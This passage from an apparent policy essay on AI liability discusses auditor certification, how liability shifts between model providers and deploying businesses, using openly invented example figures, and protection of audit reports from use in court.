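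*Both eyes open* (2023), a game-theory model of these markets, assumes that the government can make every company that deploys advanced AI use a private regulator. Ball's scheme doesn't meet that condition, because developers that dislike the standards can stay out. Brundage and colleagues suggest more practical safeguards, including rules against shopping for a favourable auditor and a public body that audits the auditors. Until those safeguards exist, a presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care is safer than immunity, for the same reason as under SB 813. Ball thinks a presumption could work but expects some developers to decline it.

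### Developers and the businesses that use their models

Much AI reaches the public through a business that builds on another company's model, and the cost of liability can shift between the business and the model's developer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to its AI to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies add their own safety training and compete for customers.

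At first only the agencies pay for accidents. The provider still has some reason to invest in safety, because agencies will pay more for a safer model. But it may invest less than would be best even for the industry, since it keeps only part of the benefit.

Tsoy then makes the provider liable too. If the law merely moves some of the agencies' liability to the provider, safety doesn't change, because the provider raises its fees to match. If the law creates new liability, spending on safety can rise or fall. Which happens depends on the product of the margin (the most a customer would pay, minus the cost of service with a perfectly trained model) and the accident costs that safety work could prevent. The figures here are invented.

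| Per booking | Margin | Preventable accident costs | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new liability | $50 | $2.00 | 100 |
| It adds $1 of preventable and $1 of unpreventable costs | $49 | $3.00 | 147 |
| It adds 10 cents of preventable and $5 of unpreventable costs | $45 | $2.10 | 94.5 |

In the last row, the new liability lowers safety spending because it makes the business less profitable. The agencies then sell fewer bookings, so each dollar of safety work protects fewer sales.

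Opponents of liability could overstate this result. It concerns liability for accidents that no safety work could prevent. Strict liability covers such accidents, but negligence generally doesn't. Lower spending also doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because there are fewer bookings that could go wrong. Tsoy also assumes that the agencies are alike, that AI doesn't drive any of them out of business, and that the risks are everyday errors rather than catastrophes.

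The finding that it doesn't matter who is liable holds only if the agencies know how safe the model is. If they can't tell, as hospitals often couldn't with their records software, they won't pay extra for safety, so it does matter whether the developer is liable.

The businesses that use AI also need a reason to check it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that when one business checks its agents' work, others benefit from the tools and knowledge that result. Each business therefore checks too little, and even less if it bears only part of the harm. Woods proposes voiding contract terms that stop a customer's insurer from suing the software vendor. This proposal would suit AI as well, but it would achieve little unless legislators also overrode caps on damages like Accellion's.

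### Protecting disclosure without excusing harm

The case for protecting incident reports without removing liability for the accidents also applies to audits. Suppose an audit costs $2 million and would lead to repairs that save the developer $8 million in expected damages. If victims could use the auditor's report in court, it would add $10 million to what the developer expects to pay. The developer would then lose $4 million on the audit, so it wouldn't commission one. If the law bars victims from using the report but still lets them sue over any harm the repairs don't prevent, the developer gains $6 million from the audit.

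Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbors for good-faith auditing and safety research "while avoiding a liability gap". Ball, Weil and Trout are all among the paper's many authors. Not every author endorses every claim, but this kind of protection may be easier to agree on than protection from injury suits. Trout and colleagues want to require companies to disclose severe AI incidents. For other incidents, they suggest a voluntary, anonymous database like the one NASA runs for aviation.

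Keeping an auditor's report out of court hurts victims, because the report may be the best evidence of what went wrong. The protection therefore shouldn't extend to the company's own test results or emails. It should also end if the developer ignores what it learns, as Utah's data-breach defense does. If an auditor warns a developer that its agent confuses two drugs and the developer keeps selling it unchanged, the next patient the agent injures should be able to show the warning to a jury.
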